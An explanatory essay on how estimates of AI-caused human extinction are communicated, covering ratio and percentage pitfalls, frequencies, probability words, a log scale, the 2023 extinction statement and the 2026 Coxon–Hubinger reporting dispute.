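In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer types of contraceptive pill carried about twice the risk of dangerous blood clots as older types. Many women stopped taking the pill, and by one widely cited estimate the scare led to 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The risk was about 1 in 7,000 women with the older pills and about 2 in 7,000 with the newer ones. A woman who heard only that the risk had doubled could not tell whether one more woman in every 7,000 would be harmed or a thousand more. Pregnancy also causes clots, so some women who stopped taking the pill increased their risk of having one.

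A ratio between extinction risks can mislead in the same way. The superforecasters put the risk from AI at five times the risk from nuclear weapons, but the ratio would be the same if the two risks were 50% and 10%, or 5 in a billion and 1 in a billion.

Giving only a small percentage creates the opposite problem, because a 0.38% risk sounds like something a sensible person could ignore. But if that were the chance of a crash on each flight, an airport with 1,000 departures a day would lose about four planes daily, and almost nobody would fly. People judge whether a percentage is small partly by what they would lose and how often they would face the risk, and the percentage alone doesn't include that information.

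Changes in opinion are ambiguous in the same way. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The two groups seem to have moved much closer together if the gap is measured in percentage points, since it shrank from 5.5 to 2.6. As a ratio, the gap shrank less, from 12 times to about 8, and Karger sees little convergence in that.

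### Counts, words and comparisons

Psychologists often recommend natural frequencies, which are counts of cases out of a stated total. They help most when a reader has to combine several probabilities. Suppose 1% of new AI systems have dangerous goals, and a test gives a warning for 80% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the harmless ones. The chance that a system is dangerous if the test gives a warning is easier to see by imagining 1,000 systems. Ten are dangerous, and the test gives a warning for 8 of them. The other 990 are harmless, and it gives a warning for 99 of those. Only 8 of the 107 warnings, or about 7.5%, are for dangerous systems, though many people given the percentages would guess about 80%.

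Extinction is harder to express as a frequency because there is only one world. A writer can ask readers to imagine 1,000 possible futures, about four of which end in extinction from AI, but that figure is an estimate, not a count of real cases. Frequencies also aren't always the better choice. In one set of experiments, people read forecasts that gave a likelihood along with a story or explanation. They made better use of the likelihood when it was given as a percentage than as a frequency or in words. Less numerate people relied more on the story. This matters for AI because estimates of the risk usually come with a vivid account of how everyone might die.

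Counts can also mislead readers who notice the number of victims and neglect the total. In 1997 the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is nearly twice the first. Describing the 0.38% risk as "31.5 million expected deaths" could lead readers to a similar mistake. The figure is correct, but it is an average over many futures in which AI kills nobody and a few in which it kills all 8.3 billion people.

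The same habit may help explain the public survey. "1 in 1,000" draws attention to the one case, so it can seem like a bigger risk than "0.1%". Someone who wants to say that extinction is possible but very unlikely might write 0.1% when asked for a percentage, but a million or more when asked to complete "1 in ...".

Explaining how a disaster could happen can also make it seem less likely. In another series of experiments, people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each route to it, even when the researchers also told them the total. A writer who divides a 0.38% risk into a dozen routes of about 0.03% each may therefore leave readers less worried than one who gives only the total.

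Many writers avoid these difficulties by using words such as "unlikely", which people understand very differently. In the Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, "unlikely" meant 5–20%, which would cover Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20%. "Very unlikely or impossible" meant anything under 5%, so the AI experts' 3%, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the public's 1 in 30 million would all have fallen under the same label. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she had to be an optimist about extinction from AI. When the journalist asked whether she thought the chance was zero, she said no and suggested about 15%.

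*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers did the reverse. "AI is unlikely to kill everyone" suggests that the listener should relax, and "there is a chance that AI will kill everyone" suggests that she should not, although both are true if the probability is 0.38%. The paper also found that when a forecaster had called an event improbable and it happened, people considered her more credible if she had used numbers, but when it didn't happen, they considered her more credible if she had used words. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is improbable, and wants to be believed before anyone can check, may therefore have a reason to use words instead of a number.

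Comparing a risk with a familiar one makes its number easier to picture, but the two are often less alike than the comparison suggests. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* set a 10% risk of extinction beside the chance of an American football team, the New York Jets, reaching the playoffs. The two numbers may be close, but the Jets play every year, so bookmakers can learn from their mistakes, and the stakes are far lower. Broad and Metz write that a gallon of anthrax, "if suitably distributed", could end human life. Nobody could realistically distribute it that way, so the claim gives no idea of how likely anthrax is to end human life. Familiarity also distorts fear. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones, which is why many are more afraid of flying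 than of driving.

A scale can allow comparisons without suggesting that the events are alike. *The Improbability Scale*, a proposal for explaining small probabilities to the public, gives an event with probability *p* the score

IS = −log₁₀(*p*)

An event that is certain to happen scores 0, and each additional point means an event is ten times less likely. The table shows estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 on this scale, alongside some of the everyday events in the proposal.

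| Event | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling a total of 7 with two dice | 1 in 6 | 0.8 |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 3% | 1.5 |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.38% | 2.4 |
| A person's birthday falling tomorrow | 1 in 365 | 2.6 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.074% | 3.1 |
| Extinction from natural causes, superforecasters | 0.0043% | 4.4 |
| A royal flush in the next five cards | 1 in 650,000 | 5.8 |
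| Extinction from AI, public answering "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | 7.5 |

The superforecasters thought AI was slightly more likely to cause human extinction by 2100 than a stranger is to have a birthday tomorrow. The scale shows ratios well, since AI and natural causes are two points apart, but it hides absolute differences. Going from 1 to 2 on the scale lowers a risk by nine percentage points, while going from 5 to 6 lowers it by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. The scale also gives the highest scores to the least likely events, which would confuse many people.

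### The 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The statement contains no probability, time period or ranking, which is probably part of why so many people could sign it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 50% can agree with it, and so can someone who puts it at 0.01% and thinks the stakes justify the effort. It also lists extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear wars of any size, most of which would leave survivors. A reader could easily take it to mean that extinction from AI is as likely as a pandemic, which the signatories did not claim.

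Polls suggest that people who agree with the statement aren't necessarily ranking AI above other dangers. In April 2023, 4% of Americans in the Rethink Priorities poll picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. Three months later, 70% of US voters in a YouGov poll agreed with the statement. The samples were different, but the gap is so wide that many people probably wanted governments to work on a danger they considered smaller than others. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the statement.

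### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years researching model training there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing to build superintelligence and wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", as Scribner reports. Evan Hubinger replied that he and his colleagues sincerely thought AI might kill everyone. His own estimate was ">10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

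Coxon ranked AI only against other human activities, so his claim doesn't cover asteroids or natural diseases, and he gave no probability. Hubinger put the risk above 10%, which would fit a belief of 11% or of 60%, but he didn't rank it against other risks. Neither man claimed that AI risk is small but larger than other extinction risks, and most people wouldn't consider a risk above 10% small.

Coxon and Hubinger were also talking about different periods. Coxon wrote that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. That means by about 2030, while Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and combined it with Coxon's date. If Hubinger's 10%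 were spread evenly over ten years, about 4.4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubled the risk for that period.

Other changes were subtler. Scribner wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity. That phrase fits Hubinger's estimate, but it would also fit a chance of 1 in 30 million. Several headlines gave a 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans, which might mean a 10% chance that AI becomes able to. Hubinger more likely meant the chance that AI will kill all humans.

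The event and the source of danger also varied. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, on "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is broader than the event Hubinger described, the killing of all humans. Hubinger added that current models pose a low risk and that he fears superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. Coxon told CNN that there is no risk of extinction "right now". A reader who saw only the 10% could have thought that both men were describing current chatbots.

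Critics objected to the number itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that the percentage makes a wild claim seem scientific. Nobody has measured or calculated anything, she writes, so the public has to trust the person giving the number instead of a method. She rejects group forecasts too, because combining baseless numbers produces another baseless number. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, she objects that there are no past cases to learn from. She also thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms, of which the AI Incident Database has recorded more than 1,600.

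Some critics questioned the motives or thinking of the people giving the estimates. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon had denied it was a stunt and claimed that executives sound more frightened in private. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz that many people who worry about AI had adopted their story more than ten years earlier and now fit every event into it.

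Shendruk is right that a percentage can make a guess look like a measurement. Readers who knew that Hubinger had given a personal judgement, with no published calculation behind it, would probably give it less weight than an official rain forecast. His judgement can still be informative, because he works on the problem and has seen how Anthropic's systems behave. Korman's point is a better reason for caution. If someone believed in the danger before the evidence appeared, their estimate may reflect that earlier belief more than the behaviour of recent systems. Shendruk's article also shows how easily details are lost when people repeat a number, since she too gives the date for Hubinger's estimate as 2030.

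### The case for stating numbers

People would still guess at the risk if nobody published estimates. Karger points out that people who hold hearings on AI risk already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large they think it is. If one official privately assumes 10% and another 0.01%, they may argue for months about a testing rule without discovering why they disagree. Published estimates let each of them say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters, and why.

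Karger compares this with forecasts of inflation and growth, which economists have collected regularly since the 1960s to track how expectations change. Regular surveys on extinction could show whether forecasters became more worried after a new AI system or less worried after a new law. Economists can also learn which forecasters to trust, because they soon find out what inflation was, but nobody can check extinction forecasts this way.

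Katja Grace says that governments cannot avoid guessing. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes much the same argument and draws a parallel with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had advised against the launch. The engineers had no large set of trials from which to calculate the risk, but NASA still had to launch or wait. The parallel is fair but limited, because the engineers could examine damaged seals from earlier flights, while AI researchers have nothing so directly relevant to extinction.

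A number is most useful when it is given with reasons. Karger accepts that a policymaker will find it harder to act on an unexplained figure from strangers on the internet than on an analyst's account of what could go wrong. He also wonders whether people whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold might still agree on policies such as making AI companies legally liable for harm. If so, stating the numbers would at least show that the disagreement about risk need not delay that policy.

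### What a talk can change

Hearing the case for danger can also change people's numbers. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and 89 of the roughly 180 people who came completed both surveys.

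The median probability people gave for extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because the median can only jump from one range to the next. The mean rose from about 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. Agreement with the 2023 statement rose from 93% to 96%.

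Newcomers changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This fits the institute's 2023 study, in which people with settled views argued for eight weeks and hardly changed their minds.

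The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, so its numbers are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The changes are better evidence, because each person served as their own comparison. But people who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Kestin and Soares both ran the event and analysed the results, had no comparison group, and did not ask again weeks later. The ranges would also have hidden many changes among sceptics, since a person who went from 1 in a million to 4% would have stayed in the lowest range.

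### Rewriting the claim

The sentence "AI extinction is very unlikely but is the biggest risk" has most of the faults described above. "Very unlikely" could mean 3% or 1 in 30 million. "AI extinction" might include disasters that some people survive. The sentence gives no date, though the superforecasters ranked AI below nuclear weapons for 2030 and above them for 2100. "The biggest risk" could mean the most likely cause of human extinction or the danger most likely to kill a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters gave different answers to those questions. The sentence also omits whose opinion it is and how much other people disagree.

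Someone who relies on Hubinger's estimate should not write the sentence at all, because he doesn't think the risk is small. Someone who relies on the superforecasters could write this instead:

In a 2022 tournament, 88 forecasters with good records on short-run questions gave a median estimate of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Some of them answered zero. Their median was 0.074% for extinction from nuclear weapons and 0.0043% for extinction from natural causes. AI experts in the same tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction from AI, and most of their answers lay between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The tournament counted a fall below 5,000 people as extinction. All of these figures are personal judgements that nobody can yet check.
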